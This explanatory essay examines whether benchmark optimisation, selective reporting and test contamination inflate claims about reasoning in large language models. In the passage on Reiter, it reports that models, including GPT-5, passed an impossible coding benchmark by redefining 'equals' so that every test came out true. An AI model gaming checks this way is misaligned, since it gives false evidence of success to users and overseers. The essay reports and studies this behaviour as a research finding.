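# Does optimising for benchmarks distort claims about reasoning in large language models?

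## What is a benchmark score supposed to show about reasoning?

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers and researchers compare them using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with a rule for turning a model's outputs into a numerical score. Many of the best-known benchmarks are labelled as tests of "reasoning", and a company that releases a new model usually cites its scores on them as evidence that it reasons better than the previous one. Critics object that developers now work so hard to raise the scores that the scores are no longer good evidence. Whether the critics are right depends partly on how much a score could show about reasoning even if nobody had tried to raise it.

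### Scoring one problem

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced the benchmark GSM8K, which became one of the most widely used tests of mathematical reasoning in language models. It contains about 8,500 grade-school word problems written by people, of which OpenAI kept roughly 1,000 for testing. Each problem takes between two and eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, and the model has to work out how many each person gets. The worked solution multiplies 4 by 2 to get 8 dozen, multiplies 8 by 12 to get 96 cookies, and divides 96 by 16 to get 6.

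A program scores the item by finding the final answer in the model's output and comparing it with the stored answer, 6. A match gets one point and anything else gets none. The benchmark score is the share of problems that got a point.

The intermediate working does not count towards the score. A model that multiplied and divided as above gets the point, but so does a model that just added the first two numbers in the problem, since 4 plus 2 is also 6. Cobbe and colleagues trained a second model to judge solutions, labelled its training examples by final answer alone, and noted that some solutions reach the right answer "using flawed reasoning".

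Writing out the steps still helped the model get answers right. When the same team trained a fairly small model to write out its steps before answering, it solved 20.6% of the problems, compared with 5.2% when they trained it to give the answer directly. These results don't show whether the steps themselves were good.

### How a model comes to answer such problems

Developers train language models in stages. They first use an enormous body of text to adjust the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, so that the model gives a higher probability to the word or word fragment that actually comes next. This produces a base model, which continues text and may well follow a question with more questions. In instruction training, developers then train the base model on requests paired with good replies, and often on people's ratings of replies, until it reliably answers. Many recent models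 then go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model makes many attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, and training makes the kinds of output that led to answers the program accepts more likely. A reasoning model is one that has learned to write out intermediate steps before it answers, and developers usually produce one through RLVR.

The check in RLVR is often the same kind of check that scores a benchmark. For the cookie problem, both would look for a 6. So a reasoning model may have had a great deal of training towards exactly what the benchmark counts, even if it never met the benchmark's own problems. (Whether it did meet them is the problem of contamination.)

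### Outcome, process and transfer

People may take a model's score of 95% on GSM8K as support for any of three claims, and they often switch between them.

The outcome claim is that the model gets right answers to problems that take several steps. The process claim is that it reaches those answers by valid steps, for example getting 6 by working out the number of cookies rather than just adding two numbers from the problem. The transfer claim is that it can do the same on unfamiliar problems, such as those with a different structure or from a different field.

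A score bears most directly on the outcome claim. If the answer key is sound and the model had not memorised the answers, a 95% score nearly establishes that claim for problems like those in the test. The process claim also requires evidence of how the model reached its answers. The transfer claim requires problems unlike those in the training material, and outsiders seldom know what that material contained. Neither of these stronger claims implies the other. A model could solve every cookie problem with correct arithmetic and still fail on geometry problems. It could also solve unfamiliar problems by a method that nobody can reconstruct from what it wrote.

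Disagreements over whether models "really" reason are partly disagreements over what the word means. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) defines reasoning as a process, a search through intermediate steps in which both the next step and the stopping point depend on what has been found so far. It distinguishes reasoning from memorisation, which is near-exact recall of text the model has seen, and from what it calls comprehension, which is answering by learned association. Because all three can produce a right answer, this definition almost guarantees that accuracy alone is weak evidence of reasoning. Someone who cares only whether the model can be trusted with the next problem has less reason to accept the definition, and will want to know instead whether the model's performance transfers to new problems.

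Nwadike and colleagues also illustrate why "unfamiliar" is hard to define. A model that has seen three GSM8K-style questions may have to reason through a fourth, while one that has seen 10,000 may solve the same question more by rote. A correct answer earns the same point in either case.

### From score to claim in two announcements

OpenAI's *Advancing science and math with GPT‑5.2* (11 December 2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking solved 40.3% of the problems in the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a benchmark of expert-level mathematics. Its predecessor scored 31.0%, according to OpenAI's launch table for the model. A nine-point rise on very hard problems is good support for an outcome claim. OpenAI also claims in the post that such gains come from better reasoning in general and not from "a narrow skill", and that the improvement carries over into coding, data analysis and the design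 of experiments. A FrontierMath score doesn't test this transfer claim, because the benchmark contains only mathematics problems. The claim may well be true, but support for it would have to come from other evidence, such as scores in those other fields or the open problem in statistical learning theory that, according to the same post, GPT-5.2 Pro solved with a proof that outside experts checked.

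The announcement of a later model makes a better case for transfer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, lists a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 under the heading "Abstract reasoning". ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. ARC Prize, a foundation, built the test to measure how well a system copes with novelty, so a high score on it is better evidence of transfer than a high score on word problems.

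The score depends on the set-up, however. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features. A harness is the software around a model that controls, among other things, what the model can carry over from one turn to the next. In the standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it chose to write, while in the other its hidden reasoning persisted between requests. Many outlets compared the 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% came from the standard harness, so the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%. That increase is still very large, easily enough to support the transfer claim.

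ARC Prize staff also examined Astra's process by reading the notes it wrote during play. They found that it had reduced the games to compact symbolic rules and used them to plan its moves, which a percentage score could not have shown. The foundation concluded that there had been "meaningful progress towards generalization", with the reservation that the games have a narrow format and fixed, closed-ended goals.

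The benchmarks in such announcements change quickly. In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) gathered the 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used in official reports on their models. Twenty-seven of these had a score of at least 80% from at least one company's models. Once a company's models did well on a benchmark, the company tended to mention it less in later reports or drop it. Scores often fell when a harder test of the same kind of reasoning replaced an old one. The published scores alone are not enough to tell whether this happened simply because the new test was harder or because the old scores had overstated the models' ability.

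### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed, because nobody can observe intelligence or anxiety directly either. They use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A driving test that involved no driving would have low construct validity, however carefully the examiners marked it.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked how well the makers of language-model benchmarks attend to this. They started with 46,114 papers from 2018 to 2024 in the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They searched titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "language model" or "LLM", which left 2,189 papers. A language model screened these for relevance, leaving 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read those and kept the 445 that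 introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. Reasoning was among the most common subjects, at 18.5%.

Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what their benchmark was meant to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, so only about four benchmarks in ten had an uncontested definition. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered any evidence that their benchmark was a valid measure of its subject. For at least part of their scoring, 81.3% used exact matching of answers, the method that awards a point for the answer 6 in the Beth example.

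Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This matters because the problems in a benchmark are a sample of all the problems its makers might have written. A model that would solve 80% of such problems in the long run will usually score between 77.5% and 82.5% on a random sample of 1,000, so a two-point lead over a rival can be luck. The effect is larger with small tests. AIME 2025, which often appears in announcements, has 30 American school-competition problems, so GPT-5.2's improvement on its predecessor there, from 94.0% to 100.0%, comes to about two problems.

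These percentages are a little uncertain. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers and agreed only moderately well. The review also covers only conference papers, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies release on their own, including some that feature prominently in announcements. Still, a few miscoded papers could not explain gaps this wide.

Bean and colleagues use GSM8K as a worked example and call it generally valid as a test of grade-school mathematics. They think contamination has probably helped to raise scores on it over the years. They also have reservations about moving from "math problems" to "logical reasoning", because that goes beyond a claim about outcomes.

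Researchers can also test construct validity by comparing scores across benchmarks. If reasoning benchmarks measure reasoning and knowledge benchmarks measure knowledge, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that this pattern often did not hold, since rankings agreed about as well across the two labels as within them. A statistical model that gave each AI model one general ability was nearly as good at predicting which questions it would answer correctly as one that gave it a separate ability for each benchmark. In one analysis of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did.

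The result from Desai and colleagues is not enough to conclude that reasoning benchmarks measure knowledge. Different things can be closely correlated, as height and vocabulary are among schoolchildren of mixed ages, because both grow as children get older. Newer and larger models may likewise improve at everything at once, and Desai and colleagues say that their analysis does not correct for such a general factor. Their result does give reason not to assume that a benchmark measures what its label says. A rise on a "reasoning" benchmark may be hard to tell apart from a rise in general ability.

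### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The discussion so far has assumed that nobody is using the score as a target. Two old observations from social science concern what happens when people do.

At a conference in Sydney in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked offhand that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once the authorities put pressure on it to control something. Central banks had begun to guide policy by measures of the money supply because those measures had tracked the rest of the economy well. The relationships then broke down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. People now usually quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version, which says that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. A University of Cambridge page on Goodhart's law traces that version to earlier work by Hoskin.

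The other comes from the social scientist Donald Campbell and is closer to the case of benchmarks, because he was thinking partly of school tests. Campbell (1976), in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, wrote that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process it was meant to monitor. Campbell had presented a version of the paper in Hungary in May 1974, so if the talk already included that sentence, his law is slightly older than Goodhart's. The education historian Ravitch (2012) quotes another passage, where Campbell says that achievement tests may be valuable indicators "under conditions of normal teaching". A test that is a good measure under those conditions can be a poor one in a school that drills for it.

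For language models, the pressure is benchmark optimisation (informally, "benchmaxxing"), meaning any choice in training, selection or reporting made to raise a benchmark score. If the two laws hold here, the result is score inflation, where part of the score no longer reflects the ability that the benchmark is supposed to measure. The transfer claim should become unreliable first, because a developer can raise a score by making a model better at only one kind of problem, even though that improvement is real.

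Neither law specifies how large the inflation will be or rules out a real improvement in ability. A developer who wants a higher mathematics score might find that the easiest way to get one is to build a model that is better at mathematics. The laws do suggest checking whether gains on a targeted test carry over to similar tests. According to an article from ASCD, an association of educators, dramatic gains on the tests that some American states used to hold schools to account did not appear to carry over to tests with less at stake. The equivalent for a language model would be a score that rises sharply on the benchmark its developer was tracking and much less on a similar one that nobody was tracking.

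## Why would incentives make scores misleading?

The case against benchmark scores starts from what developers stand to gain by raising them. Set out step by step, it goes like this:

1. High scores bring developers money, attention and publications.
2. Developers decide how to train a model, which version of it to release and which results to publish.
3. Some ways of raising a score do not improve the model's reasoning, or improve it by less than the score suggests.
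4. Therefore, published scores overstate how well models reason.

An incentive to raise scores does not by itself make them misleading, since a developer might raise them by building a better model. The argument also needs the premise that developers use misleading methods often enough to matter, which critics tend to leave unstated.

Few people dispute that developers are rewarded for high scores, or that they control training, selection and reporting. Researchers can test whether a given method raises scores without improving reasoning by applying it to a model and checking whether the model improves at anything else. It is harder to find out how much developers rely on such methods, because most of the evidence is inside companies. *AI in 2025*, a review of that year's developments, calls the apparent progress "an unknown mixture" of real gains, contamination and benchmaxxing. *Can We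 Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025) reviews about 100 studies of the shortcomings of benchmarks and lists misaligned incentives and gaming among the systemic flaws. These concerns are evidently common among researchers, but the number of papers raising them doesn't show how inflated scores are.

### What developers gain from a high score

Fodor (2025) argues in *Line Goes Up?* that researchers design new models to get record scores because these bring conference papers, citations and media attention. They fit the model's design, settings and training to the benchmarks, which makes the benchmarks less informative about anything else. He compares this with people who practise or get coaching on part of an IQ test. They do better on that part, but their results then predict their performance on other tasks less well. Fodor expects the problem to be worse for language models, since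 a developer can adapt a model to a test far more thoroughly than a tutor can adapt a person. He concludes that nobody should treat benchmark performance as a reliable indicator of general cognitive ability.

Fodor cites an experiment in which researchers trained several models on the practice portions of question-answering and reading tests. The models' performance on those tests doubled, and training on some benchmarks lowered scores on others. This is good support for the claim that a score can rise without a general improvement, though it does not show that companies do the same thing. The IQ comparison also suggests that if developers coached models heavily for particular tests, scores on different tests should correlate less. Desai and colleagues found that models' rankings were quite similar across benchmarks with different labels. This counts a little against heavy coaching for single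 tests, but developers who coached for all the popular tests at once could produce the same result.

In *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks*, the computer scientist Ehud Reiter argues that people who report misleading scores face very few consequences. Software companies write unit tests, short automatic checks that a program gives the right output, because they want their products to work, and he says no developer or company he has worked with would cheat on them. Academics in AI, by contrast, need to show that their systems do well on benchmarks, and their colleagues place little value on careful experiments that would back up the claim. Companies that sell language models have noticed, he writes, that their valuations go up when they report good scores and don't go down when "obscure academics" question them. Reiter is drawing on his own observations of the field and offers no data on valuations.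 At least one developer seems to have suffered consequences for misleading scores, which would weaken his claim about companies.

Reiter also gives an example of a high score that doesn't reflect ability. Zhong and colleagues built a coding benchmark whose unit tests contradict each other, for instance by requiring the same function to return both 4 and 5 for the same input, so no honest program can pass. GPT-5 still passed in 76% of cases, the highest rate of any model they tried. One trick the models used was to redefine "equals" so that every comparison came out true. Because honest success was impossible on this benchmark, the 76% doesn't show how often models cheat on ordinary tests.

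A misleading benchmark can remain influential because most of its audience cannot judge it. Heiner (2026), in *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?*, notes that checking a benchmark's methods takes time and expertise, whereas anyone can recognise a popular leaderboard. He describes people betting millions of dollars on one such leaderboard's rankings. Heiner works for Surge, which makes benchmarks with paid experts and so has an interest in people distrusting cheaper ones, but this does not refute his point about the audience.

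### How training drifts towards the tests

The best-known statement of the argument comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a podcast interview from November 2025, Patel asked him why models seemed smarter than their economic effect implied. Sutskever was also puzzled. Models did very well on hard tests, yet a model might introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first while fixing the second.

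Sutskever suggested that the explanation might lie in how developers choose training material. They have little to choose in the first stage of training, because they use nearly all the text they can get, but for reinforcement learning somebody has to build the environments. These are the tasks a model practises on and the checks that reward it. He had heard that all the companies have teams producing new environments. Those teams want the model to look good at launch, so they ask what training would help on the tests that will appear in the announcement. He thinks they do this "inadvertently".

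The second part of Sutskever's explanation is that models generalise poorly from what they practise. If practice on test-like tasks made them better at everything, it would do little harm. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, works through all the problems, memorises all the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does really well. Sutskever and Patel agreed that the second student would probably have the better career. Sutskever said models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem ever set and then generate more.

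The first student's contest results are genuine, so the outcome claim is true. But a high contest rank was a sign of wider talent because most contestants had not practised for 10,000 hours. This student had, so the transfer claim fails.

In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Andrej Karpathy (2025), another of OpenAI's founders, explains why developers can train for almost any benchmark. Benchmark answers can be checked automatically, as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) requires, so a published benchmark shows developers a kind of task they can train on. For GSM8K, a team could write a program that generates a million school-level maths word problems, and reward the model for each correct answer. In a weaker form of the same approach, developers generate artificial examples and train on them without reinforcement learning. Karpathy says that teams "inevitably" build environments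 close to the benchmarks, and that models end up with spikes of ability there and odd weaknesses elsewhere.

In the same review, Karpathy credits RLVR with most of the progress in capability during 2025. So he seems to believe that the models improved a great deal, but that he could no longer trust benchmarks to measure how broad the improvement was.

Both men know how large laboratories work, but they left OpenAI in 2024, before most of the training they describe. Neither names a company's environment or estimates the size of the effect, and Sutskever says only that it "could explain a lot". Other critics offer similarly limited evidence. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), for example, describes benchmarks as an important marketing tool, and mentions as a common assumption that developers choose training examples closely resembling those in SWE-Bench, a test of coding. Experiments are needed to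 establish how practice on similar tasks affects a model.

### Picking the best of many versions

A developer can also get an inflated score without special training, by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result, and the evidence for this is more concrete.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a request and vote for the better of two replies from unnamed models. The operators turn the votes into scores, on a scale where a 20-point lead means winning about 53 votes in 100 and a 100-point lead means winning about 64. The researchers used records of two million contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They also sampled live contests between January and March 2025 to find unreleased models taking part under false names. Meta had 27 of these on the main leaderboard shortly before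 it released its Llama 4 models. Google had 10, and academic laboratories had none. Developers didn't have to publish the scores of versions they decided against.

Suppose that 27 versions of a model are equally good, each with a true score of 1,400. Each receives a limited number of votes, so its measured score has a random error, typically about 10 points. Any one version has about a 2% chance of scoring at least 20 points too high, but the chance that at least one of the 27 does so is about 46%. The best of the 27 measured scores averages about 1,420, so a developer who publishes only that score overstates the model's true score by about 20 points, even if every vote is honest.

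Most of the overstatement comes from the first several versions tested. With the same 10-point error, the best of two equal versions scores about 6 points too high, the best of ten about 15 and the best of fifty about 22. More votes reduce the error, and the overstatement falls in proportion. Singh and colleagues show that some upward bias is unavoidable whenever there are at least two versions and any error. They add that this bias violates the leaderboard's statistical assumption that each score is an unbiased estimate.

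They also tested this in March 2025 by entering two identical copies of a model called Aya-Vision-8B without telling the operators. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Most of the gap between the identical copies has to be luck. The gap between the different versions is about twice what luck alone would usually produce, given the margins of error, so voters probably preferred one of them.

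### How large was the effect?

The researchers acknowledge that several of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and made both Aya models. The leaderboard's operators, then called LMArena, rejected much of the study. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, they note that the scores of the identical copies have overlapping margins of error, so the difference is ordinary statistical noise. This is correct, but a developer who picks the best of many scores is exploiting that noise.

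The two sides disagreed most about the size of the effect. According to a summary in the study, testing ten versions raises the best score by about 100 points, but a revised passage in the same paper gives about 50 points for twenty versions. LMArena objected that the original figure came from a simulation in which the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. LMArena's own analysis gave a gain of about 11 points for a developer that tests 50 versions with 3,000 votes.

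Nearly all the disagreement between these numbers comes from how widely the versions' scores are assumed to vary. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 100 points from ten versions requires a typical spread of about 65 points, and a gain of 50 from twenty requires about 27. LMArena's 11 points from fifty versions implies a spread of only 5. Against evenly matched opponents, chance variation in votes alone produces an error of about 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000. LMArena's figure is therefore close to what equally good versions would produce with 3,000 votes each. For gains of 50 or 100 points, the versions would have to differ in how much voters like them. Part of the gain would then be real, because the developer would have found a version that people prefer. LMArena calls this a good thing, and in a statement quoted by The Decoder it defended testing that helps models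 suit "millions of people's preferences".

LMArena also argues that the bias soon disappears as new votes come in. The arithmetic supports this. If a developer picks a version that its first 1,000 votes overrated by 20 points, adding 3,000 new votes cuts the overstatement to about 5 points. But by then the launch is over and the press has reported the first score.

The operators have changed some of their rules. In their reply they promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, they would mark the score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. Under Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (30 April 2026), the score of any model tested before release is marked as preliminary until it has enough fresh votes. Developers may still test several versions anonymously and receive the results in private. Singh and colleagues had asked the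 operators to publish every score, including those of abandoned versions, and to limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time. The policy requires neither, so readers still can't tell how many attempts preceded a given score.

### The Llama 4 episode

Nobody outside Meta and LMArena knows what the 27 versions scored, so outsiders can't tell how much Meta gained by choosing among them. The company's launch in April 2025 misled people in a simpler way. Its announcement, reproduced in *Llama 4* by the programmer Simon Willison, said that "an experimental chat version" of its Maverick model had scored 1417 on the leaderboard. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that the model that emerged from the 27 tests ranked second.

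The experimental version differed from the one that people could download. In a statement on 8 April, quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the experimental version was a customised model, optimised for human preference. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the model's contests. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the model's replies in these contests were consistently longer, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. When LMArena scored the public version, several older models beat it, including GPT-4o.

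Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results had been "fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports his explanation that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. If so, there may have been no single model that achieved all the scores Meta announced. LeCun was leaving Meta and said he had had almost no involvement in its language models since the first Llama, so his account is informed but second-hand. Arena now requires developers that release a model early on its site to confirm in writing that it is identical to the one they will release publicly, and it removes the model from the leaderboard if the two turn out to differ.

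### Does this apply to reasoning tests?

This evidence shows how selection inflates a score, and the same statistics apply to any test with random error. It doesn't show that a score for reasoning was wrong, because Chatbot Arena measures which replies people prefer.

Reporting only the best of several model versions inflates scores most on short tests such as AIME, which has 30 problems. If 27 versions of a model would each solve 24 problems on average, and luck affected each version separately, the best would typically solve about 28. The developer could then report 93% for a model whose long-run rate is 80%. This example is close to a worst case, because versions of one model tend to find the same problems hard, and a developer can average several runs to reduce the effect of luck. On a test of 1,000 problems, the same selection would add only two or three percentage points. But developers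 can run a public benchmark on their own computers as often as they like, with no outside operator to count the attempts. Outsiders therefore don't know how many versions a company tried before it published a mathematics score, or whether it used that score to choose among them.

Singh and colleagues also tested whether training on data from the leaderboard produces a narrow gain. They trained three copies of a small model identically, except that contests from Chatbot Arena made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training data. They then compared each copy with Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests taken from Chatbot Arena. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of its comparisons, and the copy trained with the most won 49.9%. The gain did not extend to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, where the first copy scored 66.5% and the second 65.9%.

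LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of requests judged by a language model, and that success on it is not success on the live leaderboard. It is also not very surprising that practice at answering chat requests did not improve exam scores. Still, the experiment clearly shows that a method can raise one score sharply without a general improvement. Separate evidence is needed to show whether practice on mathematics problems is equally narrow.

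### What published scores leave out

Developers also choose which benchmark scores to report, so they can publish only the good ones, as *GardenBench* (2026) points out. Outside researchers have found lower scores on some benchmarks than the developers announced.

*One prompt is not enough* (2026) measured this kind of choice directly in embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a computer can search for similar texts. These models' scores depend on the wording of the instruction they receive, and the study compared published scores with the range of scores that the same models got under many plausible instructions. Most of the published scores were above the middle of the range, whereas only about half would be if developers chose an instruction at random. The study compares this with scientists who try several analyses and report the one that worked, but it stresses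 that developers may not intend to deceive anyone. They may report the instruction that did best during development, or they may have trained the model for one particular instruction, in which case reporting that score is reasonable. Embedding models don't reason, so this finding too is evidence about the mechanism and not about reasoning scores themselves.

For language models, readers often lack the details needed for such a comparison. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring measure, the records lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. When a developer and an outside party had both reported a result, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of these settings and the developers' contained none. Some of the missing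 details may exist in documents that the collection doesn't cover. Readers also usually had no second score to check against, because only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark. Where several organisations had reported scores for the same measure, the scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half of the cases, though this figure doesn't show whose scores were higher.

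The consequences were easy to see in the first week of September 2026, when four companies released models. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, compared the tables in their announcements. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, the companies reported 67.4% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, 73.7% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, 74.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 75.4% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. These scores are not a reliable ranking, because the companies used partly undisclosed and sometimes quite different set-ups. They also took many of their rivals' scores from public leaderboards or the rivals' own announcements.

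Marie sees nothing wrong with quoting a published score if the source is clear and the set-up is the same. But a company may give its new model the latest harness, the highest reasoning setting and a long search for the best configuration, then compare its score with older scores that rivals got under less favourable conditions. Marie cites researchers who raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 percentage points just by using a better harness.

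But these discrepancies don't always favour the company that reports them, as with the scores for Anthropic's older model Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Benchmark and model | Anthropic's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, Opus 5 | 75.4% | 68.3% |
| AutomationBench, Opus 5 | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| AutomationBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 46.7% |

On OSWorld 2.0, Anthropic reports a higher score for its own model than Meta does, as the incentive argument would predict. On AutomationBench, Meta reports a score for Anthropic's model nearly twice as high as Anthropic's own figure, which self-interest doesn't explain. The companies probably used different test versions, tools or time limits. A reader can't tell which score is closer to the model's ability, although the two models rank in the same order in both tables. Missing details make inflation harder to detect, but they also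 cause confusion, some of which makes models look worse than they are.

### Reasons to resist

Developers also have reasons to avoid inflating scores. A company that sells access to a model needs customers to keep paying after the launch, and customers will notice if the model can't do their work. Heiner describes a familiar cycle in which people try a new model, find that it falls short of its charts and accuse the developer of benchmaxxing, though this is an impression and not a measurement. Fodor reports interviews with 19 policy analysts, researchers and industry professionals who had used benchmarks in decisions about adopting or developing models. Most doubted that the scores had much to do with real tasks. If buyers in general are that sceptical, inflation earns a company less than the incentive argument implies, although the interviewees had used the benchmarks despite their doubts.

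The Llama 4 episode is the best evidence that a misleading score can hurt the company that publishes it. According to LeCun, Mark Zuckerberg was "really upset", lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. This is hard to reconcile with Reiter's view that companies suffer nothing when somebody questions their scores. But outsiders could catch Meta only because it released the ordinary version of the model, which they could compare with the one on the leaderboard. They would have had much more trouble catching a company that released whichever of 27 similar versions happened to score highest.

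Laboratories also keep internal tests, and they have good reason to want accurate ones because they need to know which training methods work. There is little public evidence about how these tests affect what companies publish. Singh and colleagues report that both versions of Cohere's larger Aya model did well on the company's internal measures before they were submitted to the leaderboard. They add that a developer often ends up with several good candidates that excel at different things, and can use a clear lead on a public leaderboard to decide which to release. In that case, internal tests screen out bad models, but the developer still uses the public score to choose among the good ones. Accurate internal tests also mainly protect the company, which can know that a model is weaker than its published scores suggest without telling anyone else.

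The history of machine learning also gives a good reason not to infer serious score inflation from incentives alone. Researchers have competed over benchmark scores for decades, using test sets that anyone could download and use repeatedly, which is the opposite of what statisticians recommend. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* says of benchmarks that "they shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did". If competition were enough to make scores worthless, they should have become so long ago. This history is less reassuring about language models, because in many of the older competitions everyone trained on the same examples, which the organisers kept separate from the test. Language model developers choose their own training data, and much of it comes from the internet, where people have posted the tests and their answers.

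## How much of a score comes from having seen the test?

Contamination means that a benchmark's items or answers are in a model's training data. A contaminated model can get an item right just by recalling the answer. How much this inflates its score depends on how many items it has seen and how much more often it gets those items right than it otherwise would. Researchers can often show that a model has seen test items, but measuring how many points this added is much harder.

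### How test items get into training data

The simplest way for a test to enter a model's training data is as a copied file. Benchmark makers usually publish their questions and answers so that anyone can run the test, and developers who collect web pages and code in bulk pick up these files, or copies of them in other people's projects. Papers, tutorials and forum posts also quote individual items. Developers sometimes train one model on text generated by another, and that text may repeat test items the other model memorised.

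Some benchmarks are built from public material that a model may already have seen in training. The coding benchmark SWE-bench, for example, consists of real bug reports from open-source projects. A model may have read the programmers' fixes as ordinary code before they became the benchmark's answers.

Developers try to keep test items out of the training data by searching it for long runs of words that also occur in a benchmark and deleting the matching documents. Some benchmark makers put a canary string in their files, a unique meaningless code that developers can search for. Neither method catches a paraphrase or a worked solution that somebody posted without the question.

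### Three kinds of evidence

Outsiders seldom see a company's training data, so they have to infer contamination from how the model behaves.

Researchers can check whether a model has seen a test item through verbatim continuation, where they give it the first half of the item and see whether it writes the second half word for word. But the model can sometimes use the first half to guess an ending it has never seen. Failure to complete the item proves little, because training on an item can help a model answer it without enabling it to recite the text.

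Researchers can also measure how predictable a test item is to a model. They take the logarithm of the probability the model gave to each successive word fragment, add these up and divide by the length of the text. Text that the model has trained on tends to get a higher result, called a lower loss. But plainly worded problems are easy to predict even when they are new, and companies that offer their models only online often don't reveal the probabilities.

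The third method is to write a replica, a new set of problems as similar as possible to the old ones, and compare a model's scores on the two sets. This measures the effect on the score directly. It is expensive, and it works only if the new problems are exactly as hard as the old ones. It also can't show why a score fell. A developer might have trained on the test items or picked the version of the model that happened to do best on them.

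*Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) cites a review of 55 studies which concluded that no detection method is reliable across all types of contamination, kinds of access and stages of training. Landgrebe and Smith argue that contamination can therefore rarely be ruled out, which weakens the inference from a high score to an ability. This is fair, but how much it weakens the inference depends on how many points contamination adds, and replicas of the test give some idea of that.

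### A replica of GSM8K

The best-known replica is GSM1k, which the data company Scale AI wrote to match the grade-school word problems of GSM8K (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*). Human writers looked at three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones with a set number of steps, without help from language models. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team threw out any problem where the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks. The team dropped some more so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8K, which left 1,205.

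They then checked whether the two tests matched. When people saw four GSM8K problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, another group solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 new ones. Two language models trained only on data from before 2021, the year GSM8K came out, did about equally well on both. So the new test was about as hard as the old one, or perhaps slightly easier.

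The worst-affected models scored about 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. Nearly all models in Microsoft's Phi and Mistral's families did worse on them, whatever their size. The leading models of the time, including the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, dropped little or not at all. Each test has about 1,200 problems, so luck alone can easily produce a gap of two points for a model that solves 90% of them, or four for a model that solves 60%. A small drop in one model therefore means little, but luck can't explain a consistent drop across a family.

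Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for why the strongest models' scores barely dropped. Their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough at arithmetic to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. The researchers prefer the second explanation because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family whose score didn't drop, and the company seems unlikely to have filtered the data for that model alone. If they are right, the strongest models may have been just as contaminated as the others but had less to gain from it.

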